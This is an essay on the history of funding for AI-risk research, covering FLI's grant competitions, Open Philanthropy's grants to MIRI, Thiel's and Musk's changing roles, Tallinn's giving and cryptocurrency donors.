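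Thomas Dietterich received $200,000 for work on what he called "unknown unknowns". The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* explains that most AI systems of the time chose the action with the best expected result, based on possibilities their designers had foreseen. Dietterich wanted systems that could recognize an unfamiliar situation, rule out unsafe actions first, and ask a person for help.

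MIRI won $250,000 for Benja Fallenstein's research on simplified mathematical models of powerful AI. One aim was a better model of a "corrigible" agent, one that does not resist when its programmers try to correct its goals. A second grant, of $49,310, went to AI Impacts, a project at MIRI in which Katja Grace studied when human-level AI might arrive. The two grants together were less than half of what MIRI's supporters gave in that summer's fundraising drive.

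The panel also funded a critic of MIRI's mathematical approach. Bas Steunebrink, at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, argued that proofs about self-improving machines establish very little because they rest on unrealistic assumptions and run into logical paradoxes. He received $196,650 to study machines that make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep the ones that experience supports. Ramana Kumar at Cambridge received $36,750 to build software for testing partial solutions to the same paradoxes.

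In law, Peter Asaro of the New School in New York received $116,974 to study who should be liable when an autonomous machine causes harm. The machine is not a legal person, and its makers may have been unable to predict what it would do. Heather Roff, then at the University of Denver, received $136,918 to study how people could keep meaningful control of autonomous weapons. In economics, Michael Webb at Stanford received $76,318 to study how best to manage the transition to an economy run largely by AI.

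The only center grant, at the maximum of $1.5 million, went to Bostrom. He proposed a joint Oxford–Cambridge center to study the long-term effects of AI and develop policies to "minimize risks and maximize benefit" (Engadget, *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers*, 2015). The award came as the two largest grants to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) were running out. FHI grew by a third the following year, according to its *Annual Review 2016*, and counted AI strategy among its main research areas. It is unclear how much of the money reached Cambridge.

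The 37 awards fall into four groups. The last column shows how many went to people already in the small community working on AI risk.

| Type of award | Awards | Total | To people already in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 24 | $3.83 million | 5 awards, $0.58 million |
| Law, economics, ethics and forecasting | 8 | $0.92 million | 3 awards, $0.27 million |
| Strategy center | 1 | $1.50 million | 1 award, $1.50 million |
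| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.45 million | 2 awards, $0.20 million |
| **Total** | **37** | **$6.70 million** | **11 awards, $2.55 million** |

The 11 are Bostrom, Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt at Oxford; Fallenstein and Grace at MIRI; Kumar; Paul Christiano, a Berkeley researcher who had worked with MIRI; Seth Baum and Kaj Sotala, who had both written about the risk; and Anna Salamon and Jacob Steinhardt, who won money for rationality training and a summer program. Some cases are debatable. Russell had been speaking publicly about the danger for over a year, and counting him would raise the existing community's share of the money from 38 to 43 percent. But newcomers won most of the awards on any reasonable count. If the center is excluded, the existing community's share falls to about a fifth.

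The center is also the award that most needed an independent judge. GiveWell disclosed that FHI's Daniel Dewey was highly involved in running the competition, and FHI's people won more than a quarter of the money. GiveWell had its own ties. Nick Beckstead, who took part in its decision, had worked at FHI, and two of its analysts shared a house with MIRI's executive director. Open Philanthropy's staff attended the final meeting and thought that the panel had judged proposals on quality, without favoring established academics or the AI risk community. Outsiders can't check this, because FLI kept the rejected proposals and the reviewers' names confidential. It is also unclear how many other centers applied.

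### The results after eighteen months

Open Philanthropy published the only detailed evaluation, about a year and a half after the projects began. Dewey had by then become its program officer for AI risk, so he was assessing a competition he had helped to run. The evaluation is still fairly critical. It names few projects, to avoid harming anyone's reputation, and is based partly on brief reviews.

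Dewey thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Open Philanthropy might have funded nine more itself, and it doubted they would have happened without the competition. It was less enthusiastic about six policy and strategy projects, which it probably would not have funded and some of which would probably have gone ahead anyway. It thought the same might be true of eight grants to people or organizations in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources and included many people working on AI risk. The two grants for rationality training and the summer program seemed valuable, and Open Philanthropy later funded both programs itself.

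By this count, about a third of the projects were both promising and unlikely to have happened otherwise, a respectable result for a first attempt in a new field. Of the eight projects that Open Philanthropy's money had probably made possible, six had gone fairly well after a year and two had made less progress than expected.

By the time of this evaluation, FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers by grantees and 87 workshops in which they had taken part. FLI's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) credits them with 33 papers in 2017 alone. Yet in July 2018 Krakovna put the program's output at "over 40 papers", which is hard to reconcile with the other figures unless the annual count included papers from the earlier one. Even an accurate count would reveal little about the program's effect, because academics publish papers with or without a particular grant.

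Two grantees, Christiano and Steinhardt, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with Amodei and others. The widely cited paper set out safety questions in terms familiar to machine learning researchers. Steinhardt also used FLI's money for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference that year, and Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped the field. Christiano, Steinhardt and Amodei were already interested in AI safety, so the grants supported this work more than they inspired it.

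The government also showed signs of interest. In 2014 Russell thought NSF funding for AI safety was possible but unlikely. Within about two years, an NSF program director contacted him, partly because of FLI's open letter, and Russell argued for including language similar to FLI's in an NSF call for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like him had more influence over government funding than it had expected. It also suspected that the publicity for FLI's grants was linked to a new DARPA program on AI that can explain its decisions, but it had no specific evidence.

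### New work or old work with a new label

FLI has always claimed that the program's main achievement was to make AI safety respectable. Its best evidence is the list of grant winners. Dietterich was president of AAAI, whose 2009 panel had been so skeptical. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon was a past president, and Francesca Rossi was president of the body that runs the field's main international conference. All three praised the program in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). Such established researchers had little need for a few hundred thousand dollars, so their willingness to be associated with the subject is stronger evidence than an unknown applicant's would be.

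But this wasn't due to the grants alone. Dietterich had attended the San Juan conference and signed the open letter months before he won a grant. The conference, the letter, the publicity around Musk and the grants all came within six months, and nobody can separate their effects.

The opposite view is that the program mostly paid for work already under way. After a year and a half, Open Philanthropy had become more concerned about proposals that nominally addressed safety but continued what the researchers would have done anyway. FLI's rule against "fishing for money" was hard to enforce because its list of eligible topics included established specialties such as verification. Alex Aiken at Stanford, for example, won $100,813 to build software with formal proofs that its calculations followed the laws of probability. This might well make future AI systems more trustworthy, but it could easily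 have been part of an ordinary software engineering program.

Some of the money also went to people who were openly continuing their work on AI risk. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) explained that the award would pay for another year of the project and, with $8,700 from FHI, keep one part-time researcher employed until September 2016. The award was useful, since small projects often end for lack of such sums, but it did nothing to draw in computer scientists.

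Both views are partly right. If Aiken or Veloso would have done much the same research anyway, the grant produced little new knowledge, but it still made them visible as people who worked on AI safety. That could make the subject look like a normal choice to their students and colleagues. At an average of $145,000 an award, this was a cheap way to change a field's reputation. The grants were less effective at funding research, since Open Philanthropy found that many of the three-year projects had only about $60,000 a year, less than the cost of one graduate student.

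The first AI safety work to become respectable was mainly near-term. FLI acknowledged this in December 2017, when it announced a second grants competition. *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* noted that many new institutions and possible funders had entered AI safety since 2015, but that most concentrated on extensions of existing systems. Few resources went to the problems of AGI, which had worried the early donors.

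In January 2017 FLI gathered its grantees at Asilomar for a two-day workshop, followed by a conference of 146 people. The conference produced 23 principles for AI, which more than 1,200 AI researchers had signed by early 2018. Unlike the 2015 letter, the principles mention superintelligence and existential risk. Signing required no sacrifice, but many researchers would probably have refused three years earlier.

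### The second round and the unspent money

FLI restricted the second competition to research on making AGI safe, or to work that applicants could show was a necessary step towards it. Open Philanthropy had given FLI $100,000 of general support, mainly to help it run a call for technical proposals, which was probably this one. According to Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams asked for $47 million and ten shared $2 million of Musk's money. About one team in 18 won, less than half the 2015 success rate, although the subject was narrower.

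The awards, announced in July 2018, ranged from $78,289 to $276,000. Allan Dafoe received $276,000 for the Governance of AI Programme, which became FHI's largest team and later left Oxford. Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University received the same amount to study mathematically how people could control a fully general AI. The Anh Han of Teesside University received $224,747 to model what would persuade competing AI developers to keep to safety agreements.

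Two of the ten, Stefano Ermon of Stanford and Owain Evans, had also won in 2015. Evans was already in the field, so Ermon was the only newcomer from the first round to win again. This is weak evidence that the others lost interest, because the second competition had few awards and a narrower subject. Russell, for example, kept working on AI safety without a second FLI grant.

The two rounds did not use up Musk's $10 million pledge. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, confirms that both drew on it. They used about $7.5 million of his money, about $5.5 million in the first round and $2 million in the second. In 2015, FLI had planned to spend the $4 million remaining after the first round on the most promising areas, and it spent about half of that in 2018.

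It is unclear what happened to the other $2.5 million. Some of it may have gone to first-round projects, since FLI's rules let it increase successful grants when renewing them each year, and some may have paid for running the competitions. Musk also may not have paid the whole pledge. VICE World News later counted the full $10 million as a donation in 2015, but journalists often report pledges as completed donations.

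The Musk Foundation gave FLI another $4 million in 2021, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022). VICE World News listed this as a separate gift. If it was separate, Musk gave FLI up to $14 million in total, and the two grant competitions account for little more than half.

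## 2015–2026: Institutional money arrives and the early donors change course

Open Philanthropy's first large grant on AI risk was the $1,186,000 it added to FLI's 2015 competition. Within five years it was paying more than half of MIRI's budget and was FHI's largest donor. The change is clearest in MIRI's accounts, because Open Philanthropy publicly explained its grants and MIRI reported what others gave in the same years.

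Of the early donors, Thiel stopped giving and later publicly attacked MIRI's best-known researcher, Musk funded a new AI laboratory and then sued it, and Tallinn gave far more than before. New individual donors, most of whom had made their money in cryptocurrency, made larger gifts to MIRI than Thiel or Tallinn ever had.

### The review of 2016

In 2016 MIRI was spending about $2 million a year and had $2.4 million to $2.6 million in reserve. Soares told Open Philanthropy that with a budget of $3 million to $4 million and two years of reserves he would stop spending extra time on fundraising. That budget would pay for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones.

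Open Philanthropy wanted to assess the quality of MIRI's research, which was difficult because few people outside MIRI worked on the same questions. It asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff, since a grant would mostly pay for staff like them. MIRI sent five results, four of which dealt with "logical uncertainty", the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computing to settle. The fifth dealt with software that reasons reliably about software like itself.

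Four technical advisors reviewed the work: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, a machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research program, and staff and advisors then met for a day to compare their impressions.

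The advisors found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, apart from one paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. They compared the five results together to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial to reducing the danger from AI. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. This was their most important criticism, because deep learning has driven most of the progress in AI in the ten years since.

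MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers would be unimpressed unless they had much more time to discuss the work with its staff. The reviewers were indeed unimpressed. If MIRI's reasoning was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence about the quality of the research. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the problem but saw no better method. It noticed that Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was the advisor most optimistic about MIRI. He may have understood the research better than the others, but he had also collaborated with MIRI.

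Open Philanthropy thought it could justify giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. A grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy settled on $500,000 for one year. It had "strong reservations" about MIRI's research, but it was unsure of its own assessment, and MIRI was less likely than most research groups to find money elsewhere. It also credited MIRI with explaining the problem of AI goals in depth as early as 2001, when very few others had, and wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

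Besides its reservations about the mathematics, it thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the subject, or afraid of being associated with it. It was also concerned that only one member of the research staff, a recent hire, had much practical experience of machine learning.

Open Philanthropy also chose the size of the grant for the message it would send. It wanted to show that it saw substantial value in MIRI without fully endorsing it, and it expected to give about as much to strong academics. Tallinn had never had to consider what the size of a gift would signal, because he was backing a few groups he liked and nobody took the amounts as a ranking of research programs.

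### A fundraising drive falls short

MIRI announced the grant on September 6, 2016, soon after a $300,000 donation from Blake Borgeson. MIRI (2016) called it the largest grant it had ever received and its second-largest single contribution, presumably after Jed McCaleb's gift of XRP. MIRI hoped to double its research team again if other donors kept giving at the previous year's rate.

In its autumn 2016 drive, MIRI asked for $750,000 and raised $589,316 from 247 people in six weeks, nearly half of it in the final week. That was $43,000 less than it raised in its summer 2015 drive, from 16 fewer donors. MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) put its income for the year, up to November 11, at $1.23 million, or $1.73 million including an institutional grant. Even the larger sum would not cover the year's expenses. MIRI wanted to hire several candidates for three-month trials but could not afford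 to try them all.

MIRI's totals don't show that small donors gave less because of Open Philanthropy, although some may have decided that MIRI no longer needed them. MIRI had replaced its usual summer and winter drives with one in the autumn, which fell $160,000 short. It guessed that many people were waiting until the end of the year, but admitted that the decline might be real. The guess seems to have been right, since donors made up the shortfall by December 22. The next year's drive passed its highest target.

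### Larger grants and shorter explanations

Open Philanthropy had thought it would probably renew the grant after a year. It did so in October 2017 and more than doubled the yearly amount.

| Award | Amount | Period | Main reason for the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Some value in MIRI, despite strong reservations |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | One very positive review; aim of paying half the budget |
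| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Combined judgment of a committee |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Combined judgment of a committee |

The 2017 increase was mostly due to one very favorable review of MIRI's published work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements and improving them over time. The reviewer, whom Open Philanthropy did not name, was an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had never found anyone so well qualified who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's research. It was still skeptical after weighing all its advisors' views, but it now had a much firmer basis for thinking that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, partly because it was so unlike other work on AI safety.

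It had also made several more grants on AI risk since 2016, so it worried less that a big one to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach over others. This reason had nothing to do with MIRI's performance. MIRI had received less before partly because so few other organizations worked on AI risk.

Open Philanthropy now aimed to pay about half of MIRI's budget, and the increase depended on MIRI raising the other half. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that Open Philanthropy usually avoided paying more than half of an organization's costs because doing so would make the organization's funding "fragile". The $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and Open Philanthropy would consider giving more if outside support also grew.

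This was close to the coordination matching that Karnofsky had accepted as real in 2011. Small donors to MIRI therefore had better reason in 2017 than in the matching drives of 2010 to 2014 to think their gifts would attract other money. The limit also helped protect MIRI's independence, since an organization with several hundred other supporters can more easily refuse a large funder's advice.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI about $2.1 million, then raised the grant to $2,652,500 that November. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* says that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and that a committee on support for effective altruism had set the amount by combining its members' judgments. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* repeats this explanation almost word for word for a $7.7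 million grant. Open Philanthropy explained that grant in a paragraph or two, after writing several thousand words to justify an earlier one of $500,000. By 2020 MIRI was receiving money largely because a small group of people trusted it, similar to how Thiel and Tallinn had given. The committee did at least spread the decision over several people and refer readers to the earlier criticisms.

The 2020 grant and the second half of the 2019 award together came to $4.38 million a year. MIRI (2020) expected this to cover roughly 60 percent of its budget for 2020 and 2021, which implies planned spending of about $7.3 million a year, more than four times what it spent in 2015. The 60 percent share exceeded Open Philanthropy's usual limit and was larger than Thiel's share had been in 2010–11.

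Of the 2020 grant, $1.46 million was to come from an individual donor, Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX who had agreed to help fund Open Philanthropy's work on the long-term future. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership and found the money elsewhere, so MIRI lost nothing. Yudkowsky had no institution to replace the lost money in 2002, when the Atkinses had to stop paying and he lost his salary within months.

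Open Philanthropy's support then shrank, although it never announced a break. As of April 2026, MIRI credited it with $15,925,143 in total. The four grants in the table and a $150,000 grant for retraining people to work on AI safety add up to about $14.8 million, which leaves about $1.2 million in other support. Even if all of that came after 2020, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI less over those five or six years than it had been giving every four months. The most likely reason is that MIRI needed the money much less after the spring of 2021, when two cryptocurrency gifts brought it about $20 million.

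### Thiel turns on his old beneficiaries

Thiel gave MIRI $1.6 million, about a tenth of Open Philanthropy's total, before he stopped giving around 2015. He explained why in an Oxford Union talk that New Savanna's *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) partly transcribes.

Thiel remembered the Singularity Institute as a group that wanted faster progress and thought people only needed to be a little careful. By 2015, he said, its people no longer seemed to be pushing AI as fast, and it had become something like an "escapist Burning Man camp". He thought it had gone from transhumanism, the hope of surpassing human limits through technology, to something "Luddite". As confirmation, he read out an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky announced a strategy called "Death with Dignity". Yudkowsky had concluded that humanity would not solve the problem of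 making AI want what people want, or even try very hard. Thiel has also called Yudkowsky "extremely black-pilled and Luddite" ("black-pilled" is internet slang for having given up hope).

Thiel was only partly right about the institute. It had once wanted to speed up the Singularity, but it put safety first in its 2004 bulletin, a year and a half before his first gift. In 2015 MIRI was hiring mathematicians to make a powerful AI safe, not trying to slow anyone down, and it had more money from small donors than ever.

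By then the Summit and the talk of building the machine itself, probably the parts of the institute Thiel liked best, were gone. His explanation fits Karnofsky's suspicion in 2012 that Thiel cared more about innovation in general than about Friendly AI.

His description has since become more accurate. MIRI now argues for an international agreement to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, a policy Thiel opposes on principle.

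Thiel's opposition isn't based on a belief that AI is safe. In August 2024 he discussed AI on Joe Rogan's podcast, and *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024) gives a transcript. Rogan expected machines to surpass people and replace them. Thiel called the technology industry's happy version of that story propaganda that would go badly wrong in practice. He said that if the best the industry could offer was a future in which people went to the glue factory like old horses, he would probably want to become a Luddite too.

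He brought up proposals for governing computing power worldwide and said that global government sounded even worse to him than reckless development. He disliked effective altruists and Luddites, but he thought they were "winning the arguments", and he expected governments to regulate AI as heavily as medicines. He was unhappy about this because he thought regulation had done a great deal to hold back nuclear power and medical research over the past 50 years, although he allowed that a less cautious world might have blown itself up.

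He took the argument further in private lectures on the Antichrist in September 2025. According to recordings quoted by Gizmodo, he said that the Antichrist of the 17th or 18th century would have been an evil scientist, but that the modern one is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Yudkowsky or the climate activist Greta Thunberg. In his account, this figure promises peace and safety but creates a stagnant world state.

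Much of the quarrel is therefore about politics. Yudkowsky and Thiel both think AI could go catastrophically wrong, but Yudkowsky thinks the danger justifies a worldwide ban, while Thiel thinks any power strong enough to enforce one would also be a catastrophe. In 2005 nobody had to choose between these positions, because AGI looked decades away and the institute was asking only for research funding.

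### Musk, OpenAI and the limits of a gift

OpenAI named Thiel and Musk among its backers when it launched as a nonprofit in December 2015. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's contribution in OpenAI's first years at $38 million, and The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* puts it at about $44 million between 2015 and 2017. The higher figure may include support other than direct cash gifts. Even the lower figure is almost four times his AI safety pledge to FLI and more than twice what Open Philanthropy has given MIRI in total.

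The two gifts reflected different ideas about safety. FLI's competition paid academics to study how to make AI reliable, while OpenAI planned to build AGI itself and share the benefits. Musk had raised doubts with Tegmark about a safety program, so a laboratory probably seemed to him a more direct approach.

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. The next year OpenAI set up a company to raise money from investors, and Microsoft became the most important of them. In March 2023 Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the same year he founded a competing AI company, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, alleging that they had broken their commitment to keep it a nonprofit. He asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable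 trust.

Musk's main claim was that his donations had created a charitable trust, in which the recipient has a legal duty to use a gift for the donor's stated charitable purpose. The defendants replied that his gifts were not specific enough to create one and that OpenAI had spent the money years earlier. They also argued, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, that the nonprofit was among the best-funded in the world because its stake in the company was worth roughly $200 billion. That is about 5,000 times what Musk gave. They said he was suing because he had failed to gain control of OpenAI and wanted to hold back a competitor.

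The court never decided who was right. Such claims had to be filed within three years, and much of the trial in Oakland, California, was about when that period began. OpenAI pointed out that Musk had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that the for-profit company was created in 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or at least that he didn't know of it, until 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits. According to the Daily Journal, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to decide the question before trial because it depended on disputed facts.

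On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to agree unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and said she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot" (Goldman 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The claim that Microsoft had helped with the breach failed for the same reason. Musk complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when the three years began was a question of fact for the jury.

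Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the only case in which a major early donor has gone to court over what an AI organization did with his money. His pledge to FLI had much tighter terms, with a fixed sum each year for a competition whose details he had approved. With OpenAI he seems to have relied mainly on a board seat and his relationship with Altman, and he lost both. A jury might still have found that OpenAI had broken a promise to him. But the case gives other donors good reason to put the purpose of a gift in writing and to object quickly if the recipient changes course.

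### Tallinn gives more

Tallinn never had such a falling-out, and his giving has grown enormously since his first check, which was for $5,000. By his own published tally, his money paid for about $51 million in grants in 2024, more than three times what Open Philanthropy has given MIRI in a decade.

Jaan Tallinn now gives mainly through intermediaries. The first was the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that helps university researchers with costs and services that universities handle badly. The second, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, grew out of BERI's grantmaking. The fund asks several recommenders to estimate how much good each applicant would do with each additional amount of money. A computer program combines their estimates into a proposed set of grants, and he and the fund's other donors decide how much to give.

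This arrangement falls between an individual donor and an institution. Tallinn supplies most of the money and has the final word, but he no longer has to judge every organization himself, as he did over lunch with Yudkowsky. An applicant he has never heard of can get his money by persuading a recommender.

Much of Tallinn's support for MIRI now comes through the fund and BERI. MIRI's list shows $1,631,447 in his own name, $3,372,000 from the fund and $1,101,000 from BERI, a total of $6.1 million. Some of the fund's money came from other donors, including McCaleb, but Tallinn's support for MIRI is still probably more than three times Thiel's. This support has grown recently, as nearly half of what the fund had given MIRI was its $1.6 million match for the 2025 drive.

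Funding through intermediaries was still not fully predictable. MIRI had counted on $600,000 from BERI for its 2020 budget but received $300,000. Open Philanthropy's grant, announced the same day, more than covered the difference.

Tallinn has also kept investing in companies that build advanced AI. In 2021 he led the first large investment round in Anthropic, Amodei's company. He had explained his earlier stake in DeepMind as a way to keep in touch with the people building the technology. Donors who think AI companies are reckless may wonder whether these investments undo some of the good his grants do. The reply is that his profits pay for more grants and that the companies would have found the money anyway, though the second argument is less convincing for DeepMind, which had difficulty finding early investors.

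### Donors with cryptocurrency

McCaleb's 2014 gift of XRP was the first of many large donations to MIRI from people who had made money in cryptocurrency. Most of the later ones came from people who held the currency of Ethereum, a network launched in 2015 that can also run programs. Ethereum's inventor, Vitalik Buterin, gave to MIRI in 2017 and 2021. MIRI now lists his total as $5,411,216, more than the combined totals of Thiel, McCaleb and Tallinn, counting only gifts in Tallinn's own name.

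MIRI lists three other Ethereum investors as anonymous donors. One gave in 2017, one in both 2018 and 2021, and one in 2026. The 2021 gift was worth about $15.6 million, close to the total of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI over many years.

MIRI doesn't publish the other anonymous sums, but its page lists 12 contributors of at least $500,000, and those whose totals are public appear in descending order. If the anonymous donors follow the same order, the person who gave in 2018 and 2021 has given MIRI the most, slightly more than Open Philanthropy. The 2026 donor is listed between Buterin and Tallinn, so that gift was probably worth between $1.6 million and $5.4 million.

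Buterin's largest gift was the cryptocurrency he gave FLI in 2021, then worth roughly $665 million, more than 60 times Musk's 2015 pledge. FLI could not have sold so much of a thinly traded currency at once without pushing the price down, so it presumably ended up with less. Even so, the gift turned FLI from an organization that ran on volunteers and a single donor's grant program into one of the richest in the field.

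Cryptocurrency donations arrive in bursts. The gifts of 2017 and 2021 came when prices were very high, and MIRI attributed part of the disappointing result of its 2019 drive to lower prices. Some cryptocurrency fortunes were also unsound. MIRI lists Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, as a past contributor of $132,226. MIRI was fortunate that the sum was small, because many organizations with related aims were relying on Bankman-Fried's money when his exchange collapsed in 2022.

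These donors were more like the programmers who filled MIRI's matching drives than like Thiel. Many had come across the subject online, and several had technical backgrounds. They made their fortunes quickly in a business that respectable investors had dismissed, which may have made them more willing to trust an argument that most experts had not accepted. Tallinn and McCaleb, who gave earlier, also fit this description.

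### What individuals still pay for

Individuals kept giving to AI risk organizations after institutional money arrived, and at MIRI their giving became larger than ever. Buterin and the anonymous donor of 2021 have together given MIRI about $21 million, compared with $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy. MIRI is unusual, since FHI came to depend on Open Philanthropy, as did many newer groups that had no supporters of their own to ask for money. Individuals' share of funding across the whole field is harder to determine, particularly because so much of Tallinn's money passes through funds.

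Individual and institutional donors differ most clearly in what their money supports. FLI and MIRI are the best-known organizations to have called for AI developers to stop or pause, and both received large unrestricted gifts from individuals before doing so. An institutional funder would probably have found those campaigns harder to back. In 2016, Open Philanthropy worried about appearing to endorse MIRI and about researchers whom MIRI had put off, and a public demand that those researchers stop work would have increased both concerns. Open Philanthropy also funded technical research that depends on cooperation with AI companies.

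A less flattering possibility is that professional grantmakers thought a halt was unachievable, or that campaigning for one would make governments and companies less willing to accept more modest rules. Individual donors can back an idea that nearly everyone else has good reason to reject, without having to answer the criticisms in writing. Buterin made his gift two years before FLI's pause letter, so he did not give it to fund the campaign, and no panel ever compared the campaign with other uses of the money.
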